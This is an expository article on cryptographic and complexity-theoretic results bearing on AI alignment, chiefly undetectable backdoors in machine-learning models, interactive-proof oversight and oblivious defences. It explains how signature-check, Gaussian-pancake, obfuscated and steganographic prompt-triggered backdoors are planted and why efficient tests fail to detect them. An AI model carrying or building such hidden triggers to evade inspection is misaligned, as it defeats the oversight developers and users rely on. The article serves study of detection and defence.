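# Theorems by cryptographers and complexity theorists that bear on AI alignment

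## The ideas from cryptography and complexity theory that the theorems use

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Since 2022, researchers in cryptography and computational complexity have proved theorems that bear on it. Cryptography is the study of communicating and computing safely when some parties may be dishonest. Computational complexity is the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. The theorems concern whether anyone can find hidden behaviour in an AI system, supervise work that is too long or too hard to check directly, or tell a model's writing from a person's.

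*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model on past applications it withheld from Snoogle, which measures average accuracy well but reveals little about rare inputs. Snoogle could have built in a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output on inputs carrying a secret trigger. For example, the model might approve a loan whenever the last digits of the requested amount are altered in a particular way, and Snoogle could sell that alteration to applicants. The bank would like a test, however elaborate, that rules out such a backdoor.

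The puzzle is close to a central difficulty of alignment, with a developer in the bank's place and a poorly understood training process in Snoogle's. The analogy is loose because Snoogle hides things on purpose. But in both cases, good behaviour on tested inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on untested ones. A theorem about which checks can succeed therefore bears on what anyone can know about a system's alignment, even when the theorem doesn't involve intentions.

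Checking also matters during training. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a language model that learns to write long legal contracts. The correctness of a passage is a matter of human judgment, and an expert would have to read a whole contract to produce one training label. The developer therefore needs a way to catch errors while reading very little.

### Hard problems

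Complexity theorists call a procedure efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the input's size n. With n = 100, a procedure that takes n³ steps takes a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient procedure can solve. The class NP contains those where a yes answer has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds.

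PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. It is at least as large as NP, and probably larger. One example is deciding whether the player who moves first can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. No one knows of a short certificate for a yes answer, because a winning strategy has to include a response to every sequence of moves the opponent might make.

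Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The question was still open in late November 2026, although AI systems had just settled several related questions. That week, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now expects a proof before long. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that if P and NP were equal, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. But a proof that they differ would not be enough to make cryptography safe, because it would establish only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a cryptographer needs a way to generate instances that are hard nearly every time.

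Cryptographers therefore start from hardness assumptions, which are unproved but widely tested beliefs that a given problem has no efficient solution. Such beliefs can turn out false. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation's parameters that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so no computer will ever benefit from running it. Hardness assumptions of this kind describe how running time grows as the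 input grows without limit, so one can fail without making any practical instance easier. In principle, an assumption can also hold even though the instances in actual use are too small to be safe.

### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers usually argue that a system is secure by giving a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the system could also break something else believed to be secure. They use reductions because nobody can list every possible attack and rule each one out.

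Michael Rabin's 1979 argument about square roots is a small example. Let N be the product of two primes, and work with remainders after division by N. Anyone with a machine that finds square roots in this arithmetic can use it to factor N. Suppose N is 77 and the machine's owner picks a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves remainder 23, and the owner gives the machine only the 23. Four numbers have that square: 10, 67, 32 and 45. If the machine returns 45, the owner computes 45 − 10 = 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of N. An output of 32 gives the other factor, 11, in the same way. Outputs of 10 and 67 don't help, since 67 is the same as −10 in this arithmetic. But the machine received no information about which of the four numbers the owner picked, so each attempt works with probability one half. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is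 less than one in a million.

The procedure doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. So if factoring large numbers is hard, no efficient machine of this kind exists, not even one that nobody has thought of yet. The proofs about AI systems work the same way. In one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, any efficient test that could detect the backdoor could also be used to solve a problem that cryptographers have long believed to be intractable.

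### Looking the same to every efficient test

To prove that no test can spot a difference, one has to define what that means. Let P and Q be two ways of producing samples: honestly trained models and backdoored ones, say. A test is any efficient procedure A, possibly a randomised one, that takes a sample and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two kinds of sample:

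|Pr[A(sample from P) = 1] − Pr[A(sample from Q) = 1]|

P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. The quantities here depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. A function of n is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for all large enough n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition uses this threshold because an efficient tester can repeat a test only polynomially many times, and a negligible advantage remains negligible after that many repetitions.

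Indistinguishable samples can still be very different. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random. With a 128-bit key and a million-bit output, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so almost no truly random string could have come from it. A tester with unlimited time could recognize the generator's output by trying every key, but no efficient tester can if the generator is good.

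What a test can do also depends on what the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs to a model and observe the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the model's weights and code. The bank in the puzzle presumably has the model on its own computers, so white-box results should worry it most.

### One-way functions, signatures and noisy equations

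A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, no efficient procedure can find any input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Squaring modulo N is a candidate that depends on factoring being hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Their existence is about the mildest assumption cryptographers make, because so much other cryptography is impossible without them.

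Digital signatures are one thing that follows from it. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. The holder of the secret key can compute a tag for any message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the tag fits the message. In the security definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a forger may request tags for any messages it chooses, as many as an efficient procedure can handle, and must still have only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a new message. Anyone with the public key can therefore recognise a validly signed message, but only the holder of the secret key can produce new ones, which makes signatures convenient as secret triggers.

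Some of the theorems need more structure than a one-way function provides, and get it from learning with errors (LWE). In this problem, someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, each with a small random error. The task is to recover the secret from the equations. For example, if the secret is (3, 5) and the arithmetic is modulo 17, the coefficients 2 and 7 give 2·3 + 7·5 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17, but the published equation has 8 on its right-hand side. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but each step of adding and multiplying equations makes the errors larger, until they hide the answer. Trying all 289 possible secrets would work in this example, but trying every secret is infeasible with several hundred unknowns. A companion assumption is that the noisy equations are computationally indistinguishable from equations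 whose right-hand sides are random.

There is an unusually strong argument that LWE is hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and finding a short step from one grid point to another is a much-studied hard problem. Oded Regev reduced lattice problems to LWE by showing that an efficient method for solving random LWE equations would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short steps in every lattice, including the hardest ones. So if finding such steps is hard for quantum computers even just in the worst case, random LWE equations are hard nearly every time. A proof that P differs from NP would not provide instances like these. Goldwasser and colleagues use a continuous variant of LWE, in which the coefficients come from a bell curve and the arithmetic wraps around at 1. This variant is also as hard as these lattice problems.

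Schneier (2024) noted in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that decades of attacks on the assumption with ordinary computers had failed, but that quantum attacks had been studied much less. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack. Its researchers found the attack with unreleased Claude models, Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, says the attack weakens versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on the unstructured version described above.

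### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists have also studied how much a weak checker can achieve with help from someone strong but untrustworthy. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks questions, partly at random, then accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol must have two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness means that no strategy lets a prover get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

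Suppose a sommelier claims that two wines taste different, but the person checking the claim cannot taste any difference. The checker secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, then asks the sommelier which it was. If the wines do taste different, the sommelier is right every time. If they taste the same, nobody can do better than guessing, and the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the checker therefore has good reason to believe the wines differ, despite being unable to taste the difference. Chen and colleagues describe much the same relation, with an AI model as the prover, like the sommelier, and a human as the verifier, like the checker.

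IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince an efficient verifier in this way. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the key technique, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. It is fairly easy to show that every problem in IP is in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one by one and calculate the best prover's chance of success. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so an efficient verifier can check claims about any problem in PSPACE, including who wins a long game.

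The technique turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "x or y" becomes the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy. The polynomial equals the formula's value when x and y are 0 or 1, and it also has values elsewhere, such as p(5, 3) = −7. A prover now claims that exactly three of the four assignments make the formula true.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that results from adding up p over y = 0 and y = 1. The honest reply is x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, as they should.
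2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial's value there is 6, and the prover now has to justify the 6.
3. The honest prover sends p(5, y) = 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, gets −7, and computes p(5, 3) without help to confirm it.

A prover who claims four assignments has to send a different line in step 1, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the prover's line almost certainly gives another false value. At x = 5, for example, it gives 11, and the true value is 6. The same happens in each round until the last step, where the verifier calculates the value itself and finds the error. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that there are plenty of random values to choose from. It takes n rounds to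 check a claim about the 2ⁿ assignments of n variables.

The honest prover in this theorem may need an astronomical amount of computation, more than any AI system has. Later researchers therefore looked for doubly-efficient proofs, where the honest prover is efficient and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Statistical soundness holds even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Some protocols have only computational soundness, a weaker property that holds against efficient cheating provers and so typically rests on a hardness assumption. Cryptographers call these protocols arguments.

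### Oracles and relativising

An oracle is a source of answers that a computation can query but not look into. A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The fact that P lies inside NP relativises, because anyone who can solve a problem with an oracle's help can check an answer with the same help. The best-known use of the idea, which Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, is to show that no technique that relativises can settle whether P equals NP, because some oracles make them equal and others make them different.

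IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and the example above helps show why. In the last step the verifier had to compute p(5, 3), the polynomial's value at a point with no logical meaning. It could do this because it had the formula and could translate it into algebra piece by piece. An oracle only answers yes or no to strings of zeros and ones, so it has no value at 5, and it comes with no formula to translate. A different protocol would not solve this in general, because IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every oracle. This matters for alignment because human judgment is, for these purposes, an oracle. A developer can put questions to a person but has no formula for the answers.

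### What would overturn each kind of theorem

The theorems about AI systems differ in what could stop them from applying. Many are conditional impossibility results, which show that no efficient procedure can do a certain job if a certain problem is hard. They no longer apply if someone shows that the problem is not hard. The theorem on white-box backdoors, for example, shows that if its assumption holds, a skilled contractor could hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Tests could still catch clumsy contractors, and the theorem is not evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor.

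An unconditional limit needs no hardness assumption. Chen and colleagues cite one by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that interactive proofs with a single prover cannot relativise for all computations. For example, a computation might ask an oracle a million questions and report whether the number of yes answers is odd. A prover who lies about one answer reverses the result, and a verifier who looks up a thousand answers at random has a one in a thousand chance of noticing. A faster computer does not help, because the verifier is limited by the number of look-ups, so getting around a limit like this requires changing the problem.

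Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a protocol that requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover then has to falsify many answers to change the result, and spot checks will probably find one of them. The proof doesn't establish whether real tasks that depend on human judgment are robust in this sense, or whether people can make them so by asking several experts the same question.

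## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The bank that ordered a loan model from Snoogle can look for a backdoor by querying the model or by reading its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that querying alone can fail for every kind of model and that reading the weights can also fail for a few simple kinds. How much this should worry the bank depends on what the definitions allow Snoogle to do and the bank to see.

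### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

Let Train be the training procedure that the bank ordered. Train takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Snoogle secretly uses two other efficient procedures:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h* together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, for which h* gives the opposite answer.

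The distance can be either the number of altered entries or the total size of the alteration. In a variant for models that output any number between −1 and 1, the key holder chooses whether the output moves to −1 or to 1.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the classifiers produced by Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable, whatever the data. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds for testers who also have the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), a follow-up to one of the 2022 constructions, notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can run every query and also inspect the classifier's internals.

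Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably less accurate, and triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition compares backdoored models with models produced by Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable with one training procedure might be obvious with another. Some of the later results apply to larger models partly because they change which models count as honest.

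A customer who buys an altered application from Snoogle sees both the original, x, and the altered version, x′, and might learn from the pair how to alter other applications without paying. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many such pairs, even for inputs of the observer's choice, gives at most negligible help in producing a new one. Ordinary classifiers often have weaknesses that anyone can find, so it would be too strict to require that nobody ever find a small alteration that changes an answer. The definition therefore compares an observer who has pairs with one who has none.

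### A signature check attached to the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that needs no cryptography. Snoogle divides the entries of the input into n groups and gives each input an n-bit tag, which records whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. Snoogle then picks a secret tag at random and adds a small component to the network that compares the input's tag with the secret one. If they match, the network outputs the sign of one particular entry. Otherwise it answers as before. A key holder can give any input the secret tag by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group, and can choose the answer by flipping at most one more.

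With a 128-bit tag, a given input matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A tester who tries a trillion inputs a second for a century makes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or a little over 2⁷¹. The chance that any of them finds a trigger is about 2⁻⁵⁷, or less than one in 10¹⁷. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because until the first match every answer is the same as the original network's and so contains no information about the secret tag.

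This version has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can see the secret tag in it, and a customer with enough purchased examples can work out the tag. A digital signature removes the second weakness and part of the first. Snoogle treats each input as having three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a block σ with room for a signature. The new classifier is

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

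The network contains only the public key. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 entries of the input, which is a small change if the input has many more entries.

The proof is a reduction showing that any efficient tester able to tell h* from h by queries could be used to forge signatures. The two classifiers agree on every input without a valid signature, so the tester must at some point submit an input that has one. A forger who knows only the public key could therefore build h*, run the tester on it, and pick out the query whose signature is valid. The security of the signature scheme rules this out. Signatures can be built from one-way functions, so the theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. It holds for every training procedure,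 and Snoogle doesn't need the training data.

If the bank read the network, it would find a signature check, which a loan model has no obvious reason to contain. But the public key doesn't let anyone produce signatures, so even someone with the full code cannot find a single input on which h* and h differ.

Non-replicability follows from the same security property. A customer with a thousand altered applications holds a thousand signed messages, which don't help in signing another. The purchases might still help the customer find a weakness in the classifier that doesn't involve signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out with a simulation argument. An attacker without purchases can generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new public key into a copy of the model, and produce any number of altered inputs for that copy. Any weakness found this way that doesn't involve signatures also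 works on the original, so the purchases weren't needed to find it.

With a suitable lattice-based signature, the check fits into four layers, so adding it to a network that already has four or more layers makes the network no deeper. The resulting network looks somewhat like an ordinary one, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it would pass for one.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

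To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, they use a training procedure in which random numbers become part of the finished model. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced this procedure, random Fourier features, in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list g of random numbers from a bell curve, called its direction, and a random shift b. It computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

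where ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds up the products. Training never changes these units. It only learns weights w₁, …, wₘ for combining them, and the classifier outputs the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

Snoogle picks a secret vector s and chooses each direction g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds s to the input. For a unit with ⟨g, s⟩ = 2.5, the angle inside the cosine grows by 2π × 2.5 = 5π. Adding an odd multiple of π reverses a cosine's sign. This happens in every unit, so the sum also changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The small deviations from exact halves don't matter as long as the original sum is not almost zero, which Goldwasser and colleagues assume.

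Honest directions form a round cloud of points in many dimensions. Tampered ones form a cloud of thin parallel layers, known as Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious to anyone who knows s, since it is perpendicular to them. Without s, telling the two clouds apart is a form of the continuous LWE problem. An efficient test for the backdoor would solve this problem. Given directions of unknown origin, one could run the rest of the training as usual and apply the test to the finished network. Since the rest of the training is the same in both cases, one could tell from the result whether the directions were honest or tampered. An efficient test would therefore also yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind LWE.

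The guarantee still holds if the bank sees the training data and the random numbers. Even if Snoogle proved that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, the bank would still have to make sure that the random numbers were chosen honestly, for example by supplying them itself.

The secret vector s can be sparse, so that adding it alters few entries of the input. Sparsity weakens security, because the continuous LWE problem has only as many dimensions as s has non-zero entries. If s has 100 non-zero entries out of 10,000, a tester faces a 100-dimensional problem. In theory, it is enough for the number of non-zero entries to be any fixed positive power of the input's size, but real inputs may be too small for the alteration to be both slight and hard to detect.

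Anyone who sees one altered input can subtract the original from it to obtain s, so this backdoor is fully replicable. A more basic weakness is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger alterations than the key provides, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. So although the key is well hidden, it gives Snoogle no power that outsiders lack.

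A second white-box construction concerns random ReLU networks. On input x, a ReLU unit with direction g outputs max(0, ⟨g, x⟩). The network averages many such units with random directions and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the directions from a distribution slightly stretched along one secret sparse direction. Adding a multiple of that secret direction to the input spreads out the values of ⟨g, x⟩, which raises the average.

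Detecting the stretch is the sparse PCA problem, which is presumed hard based on the planted clique conjecture. Under this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has secretly altered a random network of n people so that a group of well under √n of them all know one another.

This backdoor also gives only a limited advantage, because anyone can move the output the same way with a somewhat larger alteration. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the variance along the secret direction is twice the normal one, adding a vector of length 1 in that direction raises the average to about 0.69. In an ordinary direction, a vector of length 1 raises it to 0.56, and one of length 1.41 raises it to 0.69. The construction can only turn rejections into approvals, and the published proof is a sketch.

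Both white-box results cover very small families of models. The networks have one hidden layer with fixed weights drawn from a known random distribution, and training adjusts only what comes after it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) write in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that such architectures bear little resemblance to the deep networks that people deploy. Training changes every layer of a deployed network, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. The proofs need a known distribution because they work by replacing it with another that looks the same. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept.

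### Why robustness is hard to certify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. Many researchers have tried to train classifiers that have no adversarial examples, and to certify that a given classifier has none. Undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to such certification.

Suppose a procedure called RobustTrain returns only classifiers without adversarial examples, and suppose there is an undetectable backdoor with respect to it. In the backdoored classifiers, every input has an adversarial neighbour, which Activate finds. An efficient certifier's acceptance rates for the two kinds of classifier can differ only negligibly, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So if it accepts 99% of the classifiers from RobustTrain, it also accepts about 99% of the backdoored ones. An efficient certifier that never accepts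 a vulnerable classifier would therefore have to reject nearly everything that RobustTrain produces.

The signature construction makes this argument work against every robust training procedure when the certifier only queries the classifier. A certifier that reads the weights could notice the signature check, so the argument then needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for a procedure that is actually robust. The random Fourier features construction may be a candidate because it works with any method of learning the final weights, including methods designed for robustness, but Christ and Gunn's observation counts against it. If outsiders can efficiently find small harmful alterations in the tampered networks, the same search must also succeed on honest ones, because otherwise the search would be a test for the backdoor. In that case, the honest networks were apparently not robust at that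 scale either.

The obstacle applies to certifying a classifier that someone else produced. It does not stop a developer from training a robust classifier with honestly generated random numbers, or from altering a suspect one until it is robust.

### Further training and averaging

The bank could try to destroy the backdoor by training the model a little more on its own data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in that weight would affect the error. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if all of these effects are zero, in which case gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They prove that any network with yes-or-no outputs has a persistent equivalent with one extra layer and about three times the size. The equivalent runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. A change to any single weight can affect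 at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output.

The proof covers gradient descent but not methods that change many weights at once, such as adding noise to all of them. The bank would also notice that its model could no longer learn anything. The signature backdoor can survive less conspicuously, because its check always gives the same output on inputs without a valid signature. With suitable units, gradient descent therefore does not change the check while the rest of the network learns normally. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

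They also prove that averaging can neutralise a backdoor when the bank uses the model. Instead of evaluating h* at x alone, the bank evaluates it at many points around x, adding bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to each entry, and averages the outputs. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the averaged model a satisfies

|a(x) − a(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the alteration. This holds for any model, however maliciously Snoogle built it. With σ = 20, for example, an alteration of length 1 can move the output by at most 0.19.

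Averaging also blurs the model's legitimate answers. If the true relationship changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d for inputs with d entries. With σ = 20 and d = 10,000 that is 4,000L, so the bound is useful only if the true relationship changes very slowly. The paper's bound on the number of evaluations is high in practice, at about 100,000 per input to estimate the average to within 0.01 with roughly 99% confidence. The bank also has to guess how large the alterations are, and if Snoogle knows σ, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger ones.

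### Obfuscated networks and language models

The signature backdoor from 2022 is non-replicable but visible to anyone who reads the weights. The white-box backdoors from the same year are hidden from such a reader, but they are replicable and exist only for tiny families of models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues construct backdoors for neural networks in general that are both non-replicable and undetectable from the weights. To do this, they assume that an honest developer who trains a network by any method also obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data.

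Their tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, their scrambled versions are computationally indistinguishable. This guarantee doesn't directly hide a backdoor, because a clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on some inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had remarked that applying obfuscation naively would not be enough.

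The solution is to put the backdoor behind a check that may or may not be possible to pass. The program stores a 256-bit string r and opens the backdoor only if a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches 128 bits to 256, outputs r when given part of the input.

1. If r is truly random, then almost certainly no key exists, since G can produce at most one in 2¹²⁸ of the possible strings. The program with this dead lock computes the same function as the clean program, so after obfuscation the two look alike.
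2. If r is instead G(s) for a secret s, then s opens the lock. But an efficient observer cannot tell G(s) from a random string, so the program with the working lock looks like the one with the dead lock.

The clean and backdoored programs are therefore indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check to the lock, so that someone who sees s in one altered input still can't make another. They convert the network into a logical circuit before these steps and convert it back afterwards.

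The result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Cryptographers have known how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions since 2021, but it remains far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem are contrived, because they too must contain an obfuscated circuit. A bank that received such a network from a firm with no reason to obfuscate would have grounds for suspicion before running any test.

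Language models pose a further difficulty because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, and assume that a suitable method exists for prompts. The key is then hidden in the wording of the prompt, and it activates the backdoor, making the model answer as a different, malicious model would.

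Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen and colleagues, 2026), no efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore discover that something is hidden there but be unable to trigger it, much as with the signature backdoor.

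### Trained classifiers and deep networks in 2026

Choudhary and colleagues plant backdoors in already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They add a small component along secret sparse directions to some of the weights in the final layers, then add random noise to hide it. Nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights, so they compare the backdoored classifier with the original classifier plus noise. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for a tester who can see all the weights. Their version of the assumption that sparse PCA is hard implies only that the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, which is a weaker guarantee than a negligible advantage.

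They argue that this is the right reference because the noise doesn't change any of the original classifier's answers if that classifier separates its classes clearly enough. A noisy copy would then be as clean as the original, and a sound detector should not reject it. But the theorem doesn't show that a backdoored model resembles an ordinary model released without noise. A platform could decide to distrust any noisy weights, though it would then reject some harmless models.

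In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the triggers worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across three datasets. But the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noise reduced accuracy, the noisy reference does not behave like the original, and if the backdoor reduced it, measuring accuracy would distinguish the backdoored model from the reference. The proof may describe the experimental models only approximately.

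Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of noticing it. In these networks, the first layer is a random matrix that training never changes and that compresses n inputs into far fewer values, m. The later layers don't magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

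Here the key is a vector z of +1s and −1s. Adding it to any input changes every entry but leaves the output almost the same, so a key holder could use it to alter an image without alerting a system meant to detect changes. To plant the key, the trainer picks z, then draws each row of the matrix from the usual bell-curve distribution on the condition that the row nearly cancels z. This favours matrices that nearly cancel many such vectors, but Bogdanov and colleagues show that almost all random matrices of this shape nearly cancel about the same number, so the bias is small. A tester's advantage in telling a planted matrix from an ordinary one is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and a simple test based on the total size of the matrix entries comes close to that limit. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000 outputs, √(m/n) is about 3%.

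Honest matrices nearly cancel many vectors of this kind too, but under lattice assumptions nobody can find one efficiently. In a trial with 100 inputs and 20 outputs, the planted vector gave a result of length 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that three search algorithms found was 0.09. The statistical guarantee no longer applies to vectors planted that precisely, though Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail. They also trained a small network, whose first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, on pictures of clothing. For that layer √(m/n) is 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much, and they left a precise estimate for later work.

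An efficient method for solving the lattice problems could expose the tampered random Fourier features in the 2022 construction. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, it would instead let anyone find vectors like z, in both honest and tampered models. The trainer would then lose its advantage, but no one could prove that it had planted a backdoor.

These attackers all control either the random numbers or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels cannot get the same kind of advantage.

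## Defending a model without finding its backdoor

Even if the bank cannot tell a backdoored loan model from a clean one, it can clean every model it receives. One co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Or Zamir, compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that such cleaning is possible for some kinds of task. The method relies on structure in the correct answers, which Snoogle doesn't control, and never looks for a backdoor.

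### Correcting a model with random queries

Suppose the correct score for an application with two entries is 3x₁ + 5x₂, in arithmetic modulo 17. The bank knows that the score is a linear function of this kind, but doesn't know the numbers 3 and 5. It wants the score of (2, 7), which should be 7. Snoogle's model gives the right score on at least 95% of all inputs, but it gives 0 on this one.

The bank picks a random r, say (4, 9), and runs the model on r and on (2, 7) + r, which is (6, 16). The model outputs the scores 6 and 13. Since the score is linear, the score of (2, 7) is their difference, 13 − 6 = 7.

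Each of the two queries, taken by itself, is a uniformly random input. Snoogle decides which inputs get wrong answers, but it cannot predict r, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 5%, and their difference is wrong with probability at most 10%. If the bank repeats this with 21 random choices of r and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is less than two in a million. Computer scientists developed this trick, called random self-correction, in the 1980s to repair programs that fail on some inputs. The bank only queries the model, so obfuscating it doesn't help Snoogle.

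The defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 averages the model's answers only at points near the input of interest. Snoogle could make the model reject one applicant and everyone whose application looks similar. The averaged answers would then all be wrong, while the model's overall accuracy would hardly suffer. Self-correction spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs, where most answers have to be right.

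Real loan data don't wrap around at 17. If incomes range from 0 to 100,000 and an applicant earns 90,000, adding a random income usually gives a number outside the range, where the model isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore pick two random points on a straight line with the applicant's data. Each point, taken by itself, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The correct score changes at a constant rate along the line, so the bank can calculate the applicant's score from the model's scores at the two points. It repeats the procedure and takes the median result.

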